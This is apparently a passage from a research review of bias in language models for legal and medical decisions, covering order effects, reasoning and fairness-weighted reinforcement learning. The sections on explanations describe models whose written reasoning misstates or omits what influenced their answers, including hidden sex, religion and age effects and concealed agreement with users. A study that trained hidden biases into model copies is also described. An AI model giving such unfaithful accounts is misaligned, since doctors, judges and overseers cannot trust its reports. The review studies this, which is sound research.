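|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in guilt rating when the incriminating evidence comes last | 1.5 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| Effect of an intermediate rating when the exonerating evidence comes last | +0.7 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| Effect of an intermediate rating when the incriminating evidence comes last | +1.3 | +0.3 | +0.4 |

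GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and the human participants all gave more weight to whatever they read last. GPT-4o was about as susceptible to this bias as the human participants, and GPT-5.2 was about a third as susceptible. On this measure, GPT-5.2 is clearly more impartial than the human sample, though not neutral.

People who gave an intermediate rating reacted more strongly to the evidence that followed, whichever way it pointed. GPT-4o instead became more inclined to find guilt after giving one, even when the later evidence favoured the defendant. Bessis and colleagues suggest that the model may anchor on its own earlier output, but they did not test this. A court that asked GPT-4o for a preliminary assessment of every file would have made its ratings harsher by about one point out of ten on average. GPT-5.2 showed a much weaker effect, and mainly when the incriminating evidence came last.

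Telling the models to act as an impartial legal expert, to reason carefully, or to be ready to justify the rating helped little. The instruction to reason carefully reduced GPT-4o's order effect by 0.32 points, leaving most of it in place, and had no reliable effect on GPT-5.2's. Telling GPT-5.2 to be ready to justify its rating increased its order effect by 0.39 points, roughly doubling it. Because the models had to reply with only a number, these results do not show whether writing out the reasoning would have helped.

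The human participants read the cases in Polish and the models read them in English, which weakens the comparison. The human sample included people who were not professionals, so the table does not show how judges in particular compare with GPT-5.2. Reversing the order of the evidence also moves each passage to a different place in the prompt, and models may respond to position as well as to sequence.

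### Cognitive bias in medical scenarios

Doctors are also sensitive to the order in which they see information. Bessis and colleagues cite a 1998 experiment by Bergus and colleagues in which physicians' diagnoses depended on whether they saw the laboratory results or the physical examination first. Doctors have undertreated pain in minority patients, while the 2026 audit of models found no racial gap in pain ratings.

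*Artificial intelligence chain-of-thought reasoning in nuanced medical scenarios* makes a broader comparison. It describes ten scenarios, each with versions designed to trigger a known cognitive bias, which researchers gave to reasoning models from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Google. They compared the models' answers with those of 2,507 practising physicians. One model mitigated six of the ten biases. The other four persisted across the models:

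- the post hoc fallacy, which treats an improvement after a treatment as proof that the treatment worked
- the decoy effect, in which adding a poor option makes a similar but better one look more attractive
- a preference for one diagnosis that explains every symptom, which the study calls Occam's razor
- hindsight bias, which judges a past decision by how it turned out

The model that mitigated six biases also gave nearly the same recommendation every time. The study calls this intransigence and measures it with Shannon entropy. If a model chooses option $k$ in a share $p_k$ of its answers, the entropy is

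$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k$$

With two options, an even split gives an entropy of 1 bit, a 90–10 split gives 0.47 bits and unanimity gives 0. Low entropy is desirable when one answer is right. But these scenarios were nuanced, and physicians may disagree about such cases because the evidence is balanced or because the choice depends on what the patient wants.

A model that rarely changes its recommendation, whatever the facts, also looks unbiased in this kind of test, just as a model that sends every patient home has a flip rate of zero. It might give the same recommendation even to a patient who had good reasons to refuse it. Some of the six successes may reflect better reasoning, but a test that only counts changed answers cannot distinguish better reasoning from a general failure to respond to new facts. To tell them apart, researchers would also have to change a fact that should alter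 the recommendation and check that the recommendation changes.

The models' answers differed significantly from the physicians' in all ten scenarios. The physicians' answers included the biases under study, so this difference alone doesn't show that the models were wrong.

### The patient's own words

Patients seldom describe an illness as a medical textbook would. Gourabathina and colleagues found in 2025 that typos and colourful language alter the triage recommendations of language models, as Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) recount in *Same Illness, Different Voice*. Singh and colleagues went further and had a Gemini model rewrite whole cases, retelling each of 1,000 medical exam questions in three voices: one clinical, one focused on money and work, and one that used family, tradition and bodily metaphor. A separate check confirmed that each retelling kept the original facts, and three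 physicians who reviewed 300 retellings found no facts missing or altered.

All 12 open models tested did worse when the patient spoke in either of the non-clinical voices, and their average error rate rose from 36.5% to 46.2%. In one case, a patient with a form of dementia called Pick's disease says, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there," which is written as "no hallucinations" in the clinical version. Eight of 11 models chose Pick's disease when given the clinical version, but 8 of 11 chose Lewy body dementia, which typically involves visual hallucinations, when given the patient's words. They apparently mistook the patient's denial of hallucinations for a report of them.

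The patients' versions were more than twice as long, often gave the age indirectly and usually added details such as a home remedy. Singh and colleagues found that length and added details did not explain the gap, and that a missing age explained only a small part. In 84 of the retellings that focused on money and work, the Gemini model had copied the whole original case after the patient's story, but the answers were still 6.8 percentage points less accurate than for the clinical voice. Gemini also wrote the non-clinical versions at a higher temperature, so the researchers do not attribute the whole effect to voice.

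Telling the models to ignore the patient's way of speaking removed only 14% of the gap, and did so by making answers to the clinical version worse. Asking the same model to rewrite the patient's story as a clinical note, then answer from the note alone, worked better. Among the 11 models that could do this, it cut the gap from 9.8 to 4.7 points and made answers to the patients' versions 3.9 points more accurate. The models sometimes invented plausible details in the rewritten notes, which a doctor could mistake for something the patient had said.

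These results do not settle the comparison with doctors, because no doctor answered the retold cases. Doctors may also do worse with patients who don't talk like them, but a doctor puzzled by a remark about spirits can ask what the patient means. The models were also small, with 3 to 24 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and far weaker than the leading systems of 2026. The larger models tested were more accurate, but the gap did not shrink.

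### Why a model can ignore sympathy but not order

Both the war crimes experiment and the Polish experiment tested GPT-4o. Sympathy for the defendant did not affect its decisions in the first, but in the second its guilt rating changed by 1.5 points out of ten when the same evidence came in a different order. So a model that is unaffected by one irrelevant factor may still be affected by another.

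Models probably ignore sympathy more reliably than they ignore the order of information because they can learn to do so from legal writing, which often discusses whether a defendant's character matters and usually concludes that it does not affect guilt. Posner says that models learn the "official story" of law from judicial opinions, and the judges in Spamann and Klöhn's study left sympathy out of their written reasons even when it seems to have influenced them. A model that imitates such opinions would learn to set sympathy aside. Opinions do not describe judges disregarding the order of paragraphs, so a model has little to imitate. Bessis and colleagues add that later statements in ordinary writing often update or conclude earlier ones, which could teach a model to give the later ones more weight.

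The tasks also differed, since the war crimes appeal depended on a point of law with a precedent to follow, whereas the Polish cases required the model to weigh conflicting evidence. In the Chinese sentencing audit, where the law allowed a range of sentences, irrelevant facts about defendants did change the models' answers. GPT-4o might therefore be more influenced by sympathy in a case that requires discretion. Researchers could test this by varying both sympathy and order in the same cases, with the same models.

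### Errors that repeat across cases

Even if a model is less biased than the average judge, it may repeat the same bias in every case, as Young and Matthews warned about medical models. Human judgements vary more. The test statistics from Bessis and colleagues imply that, for the same case and procedure, individual human ratings typically differed from the average by about 2.4 points, compared with 1.0 for GPT-4o and 0.7 for GPT-5.2. Models' consistency helps a defendant whose outcome would otherwise depend on chance, but if a court's software always placed the prosecution's file last, it would bias every case in the same direction.

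Some human errors are easier to correct because different people make different mistakes. Suppose that each of three judges is wrong in 20% of cases, independently of the others. A majority of them will be wrong in only $3(0.2)^2(0.8)+(0.2)^3=10.4\%$ of cases. Now suppose that a model is wrong in 10% of cases, but always the same ones. It errs half as often as any single judge, but running it three times and taking a majority vote will leave its error rate at 10%, about the same as the panel's. In practice, judges' errors are not fully independent. The recency effect in the Polish study shifted the human average, so a panel would not remove it.

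A model's contract advice can be highly uniform. In an experiment reported in Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, five models advised whether to break a contract for a more profitable deal when the other party could receive full compensation. When no attorney was mentioned, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract 100% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9% of the time. Lawyers disagree about this question, but a client who asked GPT-5 again would have received the same advice and not learned of the disagreement.

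The usual safeguard is to have a person read the model's answer and make the decision. Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, tested this safeguard with 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience. Participants answered medical exam questions, read an analysis by one of eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and could then change their answer. Their accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%, but in an average of 2.81% of cases they switched from a correct answer to a wrong one. One participant correctly judged that a patient with earwax and good hearing had no problem, but switched after reading in the model's analysis that the wax might be causing unnoticed hearing loss.

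When the model was wrong, participants who had started with the right answer gave it up only 10.3% of the time. But more than half of all initial answers were wrong, and the most common theme in participants' explanations for changing an answer was deference to the model as an expert. Practising doctors would probably have started with more correct answers. The study had no group that reconsidered its answers without a model, so some of the changes, good and bad, might have happened anyway.

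## Whether written reasoning reduces bias or reveals it

Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiment could read a model's analysis before accepting or rejecting its answer. Written reasoning might protect such readers from a biased model by making its answer fairer or by letting a careful reader spot the bias. One can happen without the other, since a model could reach a fairer answer while its written reasoning misdescribes how it got there.

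### A question without enough evidence

Most research on whether reasoning makes answers fairer uses the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, introduced in *BBQ* (2021). It contains 58,492 multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. In one, a Muslim person and a Mormon person ran from a crime scene shortly before a bomb exploded. The model has to say who probably planted the bomb, and can choose the Muslim person, the Mormon person or "not enough info", which is the correct answer.

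Other versions of the questions supply the missing evidence. If the text added that the Mormon person had been carrying explosives, for example, the correct answer would be that person. These versions catch models that avoid stereotypes by always answering "not enough info".

Reasoning could help with the ambiguous version because the model can check the text and find that it doesn't identify the bomber. A model that must answer immediately may rely on an association between Muslims and terrorism. But a model also predicts each new sentence from the ones it has already written, so a stereotype that appears early can become a premise for the reasoning that follows.

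*Evaluating Social Biases in LLM Reasoning* (Wu, Tao and colleagues, 2025) shows both processes in one answer to the bomb question. The answer came from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained on reasoning from the larger DeepSeek-R1. The model first wrote that neither person's motives were known, which pointed to the correct answer. It then discussed each group's beliefs, mentioned bombings by some Muslim extremists, described Mormons as unlikely to carry out a bombing, and chose the Muslim person.

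### DeepSeek-R1 against ordinary models

Wu and colleagues compared two of these small DeepSeek-R1 variants with ordinary models of the same size and family. Luo, Maab and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (October 2025) and got a different result on ambiguous questions. The table shows the share of correct answers, with the ordinary model first and the DeepSeek-R1 variant second.

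| Models and study | Ambiguous questions | Questions with enough evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Wu and colleagues | 82% → 90% | 79% → 95% |
| Llama 8B, Luo and colleagues | 80.0% → 78.9% | 87.7% → 90.5% |
| Qwen 32B, Wu and colleagues | 93% → 95% | 93% → 97% |
| Qwen 32B, Luo and colleagues | 98.7% → 91.7% | 89.7% → 95.4% |

Both studies found that the reasoning models used available evidence better, but the studies' results differ on whether they were better at recognising that evidence was missing.

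The prompts may explain the disagreement. Luo and colleagues also told the ordinary models to reason step by step, so they compared two kinds of training rather than reasoning with no reasoning. Wu and colleagues wrote a different prompt for each reasoning model. In both studies the models also differed in their training data, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge.

Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning raised accuracy without reducing bias, but their bias score counts only the answers that named someone, so it measures the kind of mistake a model makes, not how often it makes one. They also define the score inconsistently, once as the share of these answers that match the stereotype and once as the share that do not. Under the first definition, the Llama model gave a stereotyped answer to about 10% of all ambiguous questions and its reasoning counterpart to 5%. Under the second, the figures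 are 8% and 5%. For Qwen, the share stayed at about 2.5% under the first definition and fell from 4.6% to 2.5% under the second. Their data therefore suggest that the smaller reasoning model, Llama's counterpart, gave fewer stereotyped answers than Llama did.

Luo and colleagues used a clearer measure, the number of stereotyped answers minus the number of counter-stereotyped answers, as a share of all ambiguous questions. The reasoning model scored higher in all three pairs they tested, but the increase was much larger for Qwen 32B (from 1.0% to 5.2%) than for Llama 8B (from 7.1% to 7.9%).

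The researchers also made two reasoning models skip their reasoning by inserting a statement that the model had finished thinking. Average accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points and bias increased. This doesn't show that reasoning makes models fairer in general, because a model trained to reason first may do badly at any task when it has to answer immediately.

### Repeated stereotypes and invented details

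Luo and colleagues looked for reasoning errors in 50 incorrect answers in which the model had changed direction several times, with words such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", and noticed two patterns. Some answers repeated a stereotype and used it as the main argument, and some added irrelevant or invented details that supported a biased story. Three annotators then checked 300 examples and found repeated stereotypes in 85% and irrelevant or invented details in 74%. Agreement among the annotators was moderate.

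These percentages cover only reasoning that led to wrong answers, so they do not show how often the same patterns occur in reasoning that leads to correct ones. Wu and colleagues found that the reasoning behind correct answers also sometimes contained one or two biased steps, and in some of these cases the model had raised a stereotype to reject it.

In Luo and colleagues' tests, it did no harm when the model changed direction once or twice while reasoning, but when it did so three or more times, accuracy dropped sharply and bias rose on ambiguous questions. The length of the reasoning was only weakly related to whether the answer was correct.

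There is some evidence that the content of the reasoning affects the answer. When Wu and colleagues deleted the steps that GPT-4o had rated as biased and gave the remaining text to ordinary models, the models' accuracy rose. Deleting those steps also removes much of the argument for the wrong answer, so some improvement was likely. In *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) inserted unbiased reasoning into the prompts of five open models and got less biased answers from all of them. Inserting biased reasoning made the answers more biased. Reward models that grade each step, covered in a later section, depend on this link between reasoning and answer.

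### When a model abstains

The cleanest comparison uses the same model with and without reasoning. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (Pearman, Osborne and colleagues, May 2026) tested five open models this way on four sets of ambiguous questions about gender. The researchers added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt and counted how often each model correctly declined to choose.

On BBQ, reasoning raised the rate of declining to answer from 43% to 76% for Llama-3-8B and from 64% to 95% for Mistral-7B. Qwen2.5-7B declined 98% of the time without reasoning, so it had little room to improve. On questions about gender and wealth, however, reasoning lowered the rate from 85% to 68% for QwQ, a model trained to reason. Step-by-step prompting therefore helped the models that declined least often on BBQ, but it did not help consistently.

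Three of the researchers labelled 257 chains of reasoning for seven behaviours, then used the labels to train classifiers that sorted another 27,308. Only one behaviour, stating that the question lacked the information needed, was associated with correct answers. Logical coherence was about equally common whichever answer the model gave. Some biased answers came with openly biased statements, but in other cases the model contradicted its own reasoning, altered the facts in the prompt or relied on a quirk of grammar.

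Pearman and colleagues also trained small programs, called probes, to predict a model's answer from its internal activity. The probes usually succeeded whether or not the model reasoned step by step, so the researchers conclude that the gender bias remains inside the model. This is weak evidence, because a model's internal activity must contain information about its upcoming answer, biased or not.

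Abstaining is also a mistake when the evidence is sufficient. In *BIASTRACE*, Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) told Qwen3-14B to use only the facts provided and to watch for bias. Its error rate on ambiguous questions fell from 1.3% to 0.16%, but its error rate on questions with enough evidence rose from 11% to 29%, mostly because it over-corrected and answered "unknown". In the emergency department, the doctor must either send the woman with chest tightness home or keep her for a second troponin test, and ordering the test is the equivalent of abstaining.

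### Larger models and word associations

Reasoning had a much larger effect in some commercial models. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) adapted a psychological test in which the model matches words with groups, for example by pairing career and family words with "Ben" or "Julia". A score of 1 means every match follows the stereotype, and 0 means the matches are balanced.

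Switching on reasoning lowered Claude Opus 4.1's average bias score from 0.59 to 0.18 across 15 stereotypes. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 0.13, compared with 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but these are different models, so the gap may not be due to reasoning alone. The scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B hardly changed. The largest reduction was in the association between race and guilt. This is encouraging for legal uses, but the test involves matching words, which is very different from judging a defendant.

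Reasoning did not reduce associations unrelated to social groups, so it may have helped Claude and o3 recognise familiar stereotypes and respond to them as their developers had trained them to. If so, it would be less effective at reducing a bias that does not look like a stereotype, such as treating "recent divorce" as a sign of panic.

These results suggest that reasoning often helps a model that would otherwise guess, but can harm one that already abstains when it should. None of these studies compared a model's medical or legal decisions with and without reasoning. The reasoning model that mitigated six of ten cognitive biases in medical scenarios was compared with physicians, not with the same model answering directly.

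To settle whether written reasoning reduces bias or reveals it, researchers would need a model that works well with reasoning on or off. They could give it matched medical and legal cases in both modes, repeat each case many times, and include cases with enough evidence to decide. The results would show that reasoning makes the model fairer if it narrowed the differences in how the model treats otherwise identical people without producing more wrong or evasive answers.

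### What explanations leave out

When written reasoning does not remove a bias, it may also fail to show that bias to a doctor or judge. Turpin and colleagues gave an early warning of this in 2023. They used a version of BBQ with 2,592 questions, according to *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026), and found that models relied on social stereotypes that their explanations did not mention. The models' explanations could also hide a tendency to agree with the user.

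In a simple example based on that work, Matton, Ness and colleagues (*Walk the Talk?*, 2025) asked GPT-3.5 to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When they swapped the candidates' sexes and kept everything else the same, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, in 70%. The explanations cited age and skills but never sex. In the second version, one explanation praised the older candidate's life and work experience, although the model had usually rejected the same candidate when described as a man.

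An explanation is faithful if it identifies what actually influenced the answer. To measure this, Matton and colleagues change one feature of a question at a time. Let $C_m$ be the effect of feature $m$, meaning how far the model's distribution of answers moves when the feature changes, and let $E_m$ be the share of explanations that cite the feature as a reason. The faithfulness of the model on question $x$ is the correlation between the two across all the features in the question:

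$$F(x)=\operatorname{corr}(C,E)$$

A high score means that the explanations cite influential features more often than unimportant ones. In the nursing example, sex lowers the score because it has a large effect but the explanations never mention it. Matton and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on medical questions, and found that some explanations misstated which clinical evidence had affected the answer.

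More recent models can also leave out of their written reasoning what influenced their decisions. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admission decisions. When a loan application mentioned a minority religion, Claude Sonnet 4 approved it 3.7 percentage points more often, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision had changed. In one pair of applications with the same debt-to-income ratio, it called the ratio a decisive problem in one and said good credit outweighed it in the other.

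However, Arcuschin and colleagues set aside many other factors because the models cited them as reasons. The hidden effects of sex and race in hiring were small, about 3 to 5 percentage points, and favoured women and Black applicants.

### Biased reasoning and biased answers

Rajwal and colleagues tested whether bias in a model's reasoning correlates with bias in its answers. For five open models and 11 kinds of bias, the correlation was below 0.6 in most cases. They conclude that models that give biased answers do not always show bias in their reasoning.

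A correlation just under 0.6 would still be useful, and errors in measurement may have lowered it. Another language model, Llama-3-70B, decided which reasoning counted as biased. If a measure of biased reasoning had a reliability of 0.7 and a measure of biased answers 0.9, a true correlation of 0.75 would appear as

$$0.75\times\sqrt{0.7\times0.9}\approx0.60$$

These reliabilities are invented, but they show that the true link could be stronger than the measured one. It would still be too weak for a reader to judge a single answer by its reasoning.

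BiasTrace, the method of Ramineni and colleagues, uses a language model to label each chain of reasoning for prejudiced language and other behaviours, such as making unsupported assumptions about a group, using outside knowledge about a group, and overthinking. Overthinking means repeated doubt or returning to the same options more than three times. The researchers labelled 250,976 chains from Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-120B, and used the two Qwen models to study which behaviours predicted stereotyped wrong answers.

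Overthinking was the strongest predictor of biased answers. Unsupported assumptions about a group were not a significant predictor overall, but they mattered much more on ambiguous questions, where most of the stereotyped answers occurred, so a stereotype stated in the reasoning is still worth taking seriously. Overthinking may not cause the bias, because a model is likely to go back and forth on close calls, where irrelevant cues have the most influence anyway.

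The clearest warning signs were overthinking combined with assumptions or outside knowledge about a group. Up to 30% of the answers with these signs were biased, compared with 0.72% overall. If a reader rejected all such answers, at least 70% of the rejected answers would be unbiased.

Ramineni and colleagues also tested the method on COMPAS data about 500 defendants. GPT-OSS-120B's true-positive rates for African American and white defendants differed by 14 percentage points. BiasTrace's scores correlated at 0.38 with each defendant's contribution to the gaps between the groups, compared with 0.32 for a simpler rating of bias. But the formula assigns zero contribution to anyone the model predicts will not reoffend, so some of this correlation may only show that the method flags harsh predictions.

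### Three biases planted in a medical model

In most of these studies, nobody knows for certain what caused a particular answer. Wang, Bau and Wallace came closer to certainty in *How to Train Your Model Organism* (October 2026) by training biases into copies of Llama-3.1-8B. They trained some copies to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis when the patient was a woman, others to choose aggressive treatment for patients aged 19, 23 or 28, and others to choose low doses for Asian patients.

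The researchers trained the models only on the final choice, without showing them biased reasoning. They then asked for step-by-step reasoning on test questions, and another model judged whether that reasoning used the patient's sex, age or race. The table covers only the cases in which the model chose the biased answer.

| Planted bias | Trained models | Share of biased answers whose reasoning disclosed it |
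|---|---|---|
| Low doses for Asian patients | 61 | 79% |
| Rheumatoid arthritis in women | 59 | 44% |
| Aggressive treatment for young patients | 43 | 9% |

The way the researchers built the cases may explain part of the difference. Medical exam questions rarely state the patient's race, so the researchers had to add it, and a model may be more likely to mention an added detail. Age is a routine part of a case and easier to leave unmentioned. Aggressive treatment was also the right choice for some young patients, so some of the answers that didn't mention age may not have depended on it.

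A doctor may not recognise a model's bias even when its written reasoning discloses it. One of the models chose the lowest dose for a 35-year-old Asian man and explained that genetic differences might affect how he metabolised the drug. Ancestry does affect the right dose of some medicines, so a doctor could easily accept this explanation as good pharmacology.

The experiment used a small model from 2024 with strong, artificial biases. A model that learns a bias from medical writing also learns the arguments that come with it, and might disclose the bias more often or justify it better. The disclosure rates show that written reasoning can leave most of a bias undisclosed, but they do not predict how often a leading model in December 2026 would disclose one.

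### A reader with only the explanation

A doctor or judge has good reason to re-examine a model's recommendation if the explanation relies on a patient's race or a defendant's religion. But an explanation that leaves these out is weak evidence of fairness, because a trait can bias a recommendation without being mentioned. With a disclosure rate of 9%, a doctor who saw one recommendation biased by a young patient's age would have about a one in eleven chance of finding age among the stated reasons.

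*Robust or Suggestible?* (2025) found that ChatGPT-4o referred to patients' social circumstances more explicitly than a medical version of Llama when assessing drug safety. This does not make ChatGPT-4o more biased, because a model can mention a feature that has no effect on its answer and can also be influenced by features it leaves out.

Biased reasoning can do harm even when the answer is correct. Deb Purkayastha and colleagues point out that a model may add assumptions about a patient's lifestyle, pain or willingness to take medicine without changing its answer. A doctor who reads these assumptions may ask different questions or copy the assumptions into the record.

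A counterfactual audit of the case is a better check, but one rerun is not enough. In the earlier example, where the model recommended the troponin test in 60% of runs for a man and 40% for a woman, a doctor would need about 97 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few doctors or judges could do this for each case, so the hospital or court would have to audit the model beforehand.

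Researchers could test whether written reasoning helps readers detect bias by planting biases of known strength in a current model and keeping an unbiased copy. Doctors and judges would review recommendations from both versions in their own fields, some with reasoning and some without, and say which ones they thought were biased. Reasoning would be a useful safeguard if it helped them catch more of the biased recommendations without making them reject more of the sound ones.

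## Giving under-represented patients more weight in reinforcement learning

Readers can rarely detect a biased recommendation from its written reasoning, so developers have good reason to reduce bias during training. One way is to change how much weight each patient gets in reinforcement learning. This targets error-rate gaps, where a model diagnoses some groups less accurately than others, but it does not directly address a model that changes its advice when "he" is replaced with "she".

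The main medical example is EQPO, which Dai and colleagues first posted in October 2025 as FairGRPO and later revised. It modifies GRPO, which scores each answer against the model's other answers to the same prompt.

### How ordinary GRPO can widen a gap

Because GRPO weights all prompts equally, a small group has little influence on the model. This does little harm when what the model learns from other groups also applies to the small one. For example, a broken rib looks much the same on the X-rays of men and women. But younger women usually have denser breast tissue, which can hide a tumour on a mammogram, so a model trained mostly on older women may miss tumours in younger ones.

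In *DISCO Balances the Scales*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested how an uneven mix of subjects in the training data affects a model's performance on text questions. They trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 4,000 questions about four subjects, with one subject supplying 75% of the questions in each skewed mix. Each skewed model did better on its dominant subject than a model trained on an even mix, and worse on every other subject. The losses were small, at most 2.7 percentage points. Most training methods, not just GRPO, would probably show a similar effect.

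GRPO's other weakness is more specific: a prompt whose answers are all right or all wrong teaches the model nothing. If the model is right with probability $p$ and writes $n$ answers, the chance of such a silent prompt is

$$p^n+(1-p)^n$$

Dai and colleagues used ten answers per prompt. With that many answers, the chance of getting no signal is 0.2% for a case that the model gets right half the time and 60% for a case that it gets right 5% of the time. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) applied the formula to 215,608 maths problems and found that 44% would give no signal with eight answers each. That figure includes easy problems whose eight answers would all be right.

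In Dai and colleagues' experiments, Qwen-2.5-VL-7B was at least 97% accurate on skin lesions in every age group up to 75 after ordinary GRPO training, but its error rates imply that it called every lesion benign. We would expect this if the model missed the rare cancers in all ten answers, so that training gave it no signal to change. It was least accurate for patients over 75, because about 11% of their lesions were malignant. Its cancer detection rate was still equal across age groups, because it was zero in all of them.

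GRPO gives no weight to cases the model never solves, but it gives some to hard cases the model sometimes gets right. Bay and Yearick prove that, with rewards of 0 and 1, the size of a prompt's update is proportional to the standard deviation of its rewards. The standard deviation is 0.3 when one answer in ten is correct and 0.5 when half are, so the harder case produces an update 60% as large, if the right and wrong answers differ equally in both cases. In Dr. GRPO, a simpler variant that does not divide by the standard deviation, the update would be 36% as large, so GRPO gives difficult cases relatively more weight.

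In Dai and colleagues' training runs, gaps between demographic groups grew during ordinary reinforcement learning, even as average performance improved. This is direct evidence that training can widen a gap, though it comes from a few runs on one image dataset.

### How EQPO changes the weights

EQPO alters the advantages and leaves the rest of GRPO unchanged. The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute each answer's ordinary GRPO advantage, which is its reward minus the mean for that prompt, divided by the standard deviation.
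2. Put each patient in a group by recorded age or sex. Where the records lack this information, cluster patients whose answers earned similar rewards.
3. Divide each advantage by $T_g=\sqrt{N_g}\,\bar r_g$, where $N_g$ is the number of the group's patients in the current batch and $\bar r_g$ is their mean reward. Then divide by the same quantity for the whole data set, so that a large collection of chest X-rays does not swamp a small collection of ultrasounds.
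4. Divide all the results by their standard deviation across the batch, which keeps the overall size of the update steady.

If developers multiplied a group's rewards by ten before dividing them by their standard deviation, the standard deviation would also become ten times larger and the extra weight would cancel out. Zhou and colleagues multiply the rewards but avoid this problem by leaving out the division.

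Suppose a batch contains 400 patients from one group and 4 from another, all from the same data set, and the model is right half the time for both. The larger group has $T=\sqrt{400}\times0.5=10$ and the smaller has $T=\sqrt4\times0.5=1$. A correct answer with an advantage of +2 therefore keeps its 2 if the patient belongs to the smaller group but drops to 0.2 if the patient belongs to the larger one. (The data-set adjustment and the final rescaling affect both equally.)

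Under ordinary GRPO, the smaller group's share of the update is $4/404$, or about 1%. Under EQPO, each of its patients counts ten times as much, so the share is

$$\frac{4\times10}{4\times10+400}\approx9.1\%$$

The larger group still supplies 91%. The method also favours groups with low mean rewards, so if the model were right for 40% of the smaller group and 80% of the larger one, the smaller group's share would rise to about 17%. This helps patients for whom the model is more often wrong, but it also gives extra weight to groups whose rewards are low only because their recorded diagnoses are unreliable.

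Giving a smaller group a larger share of the update does not guarantee a proportional improvement for that group. Dai and colleagues argue that the group would keep its early gains because GRPO's penalty for drifting from the starting model eventually halts training. They switched that penalty off in their experiments, so the experiments did not test this argument.

The square root is a compromise. Dividing by $N_g$ itself would give the two groups equal shares, but Dai and colleagues found that such extreme weights made training unstable. On QoQ-Med3-8B, these weights narrowed some gaps further but reduced the average F1 score from 0.302 to 0.272. Zhou and colleagues also got the best average results from their mildest weights, which grow with the logarithm of a subject's rarity.

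### Results on seven sets of medical images

Dai and colleagues trained three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters: the medical models QoQ-Med3-8B and MedGemma-4B, and the general-purpose Qwen-2.5-VL-7B. They used seven public data sets containing about 280,000 images, three-quarters of them chest X-rays. The rest are brain scans, mammograms, lung ultrasounds and images of skin lesions, which come from three of the data sets. The researchers compared results for men and women and across four age bands, but did not study race.

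EQPO was tested against ordinary GRPO and two established remedies. One of these, resampling, draws patients from small groups more often, so each group appears about equally often in training. The model then trains on the same few patients repeatedly and may memorise them.

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, concentrates on whichever group the model currently serves worst, whatever its size. Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, give its objective as

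$$\min_\theta\max_q\sum_b q_b L_b(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $L_b$ is the average loss (a measure of error) for group $b$, and the weights $q_b$ add up to 1. The weights are chosen to make the total loss as large as possible, which puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss. Training can then reduce the total only by improving the model's performance on that group. In practice, developers shift the weights gradually so that training does not switch abruptly from one group to another.

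In the table, the detection gap is the difference in true-positive rates between the best-served and worst-served groups. The parity gap is the corresponding difference in the share of positive diagnoses that are wrong. Both are in percentage points.

| Model and training | Detection gap | Parity gap | F1 gap | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QoQ-Med3-8B, GRPO | 10.38 | 16.63 | 0.092 | 0.301 |
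| QoQ-Med3-8B, EQPO | 5.49 | 22.66 | 0.053 | 0.302 |
| QoQ-Med3-8B, EQPO without labels | 5.70 | 30.59 | 0.072 | 0.294 |
| MedGemma-4B, GRPO | 6.48 | 22.42 | 0.080 | 0.312 |
| MedGemma-4B, resampling | 6.66 | 23.76 | 0.084 | 0.284 |
| MedGemma-4B, Group DRO | 7.37 | 16.04 | 0.087 | 0.327 |
| MedGemma-4B, EQPO | 6.66 | 11.67 | 0.072 | 0.322 |
| MedGemma-4B, EQPO without labels | 11.56 | 25.15 | 0.107 | 0.351 |
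| Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, GRPO | 9.09 | 11.39 | 0.097 | 0.255 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, resampling | 8.09 | 21.56 | 0.064 | 0.266 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, Group DRO | 7.41 | 14.51 | 0.065 | 0.259 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, EQPO | 5.55 | 16.80 | 0.045 | 0.265 |

With group labels, EQPO narrowed the F1 gap on all three models without lowering the average F1 score. On QoQ-Med3-8B, it also nearly halved the detection gap and raised accuracy from 76.6% to 78.7%. On Qwen, accuracy stayed at about 81% with EQPO but fell to 74% with resampling and 75% with Group DRO.

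The parity gap instead widened on two of the three models. On QoQ-Med3-8B it grew from 16.63 to 22.66 points, so a doctor would have more reason to trust a positive diagnosis in some groups than in others. A method can narrow one gap and widen another because each gap measures a different kind of equality, as a later section explains.

The paper's best-known figures, from the October 2025 version, are a 27.2% smaller parity gap and a 12.49% higher F1 score. Both come from MedGemma-4B, but no single trained model achieved both. EQPO with labels had a parity gap of 11.67, compared with 16.04 for Group DRO. EQPO without labels had an F1 score of 0.351, compared with 0.312 for ordinary GRPO. With labels, EQPO improved F1 by only 3% over GRPO, and without labels, its parity gap was wider than GRPO's.

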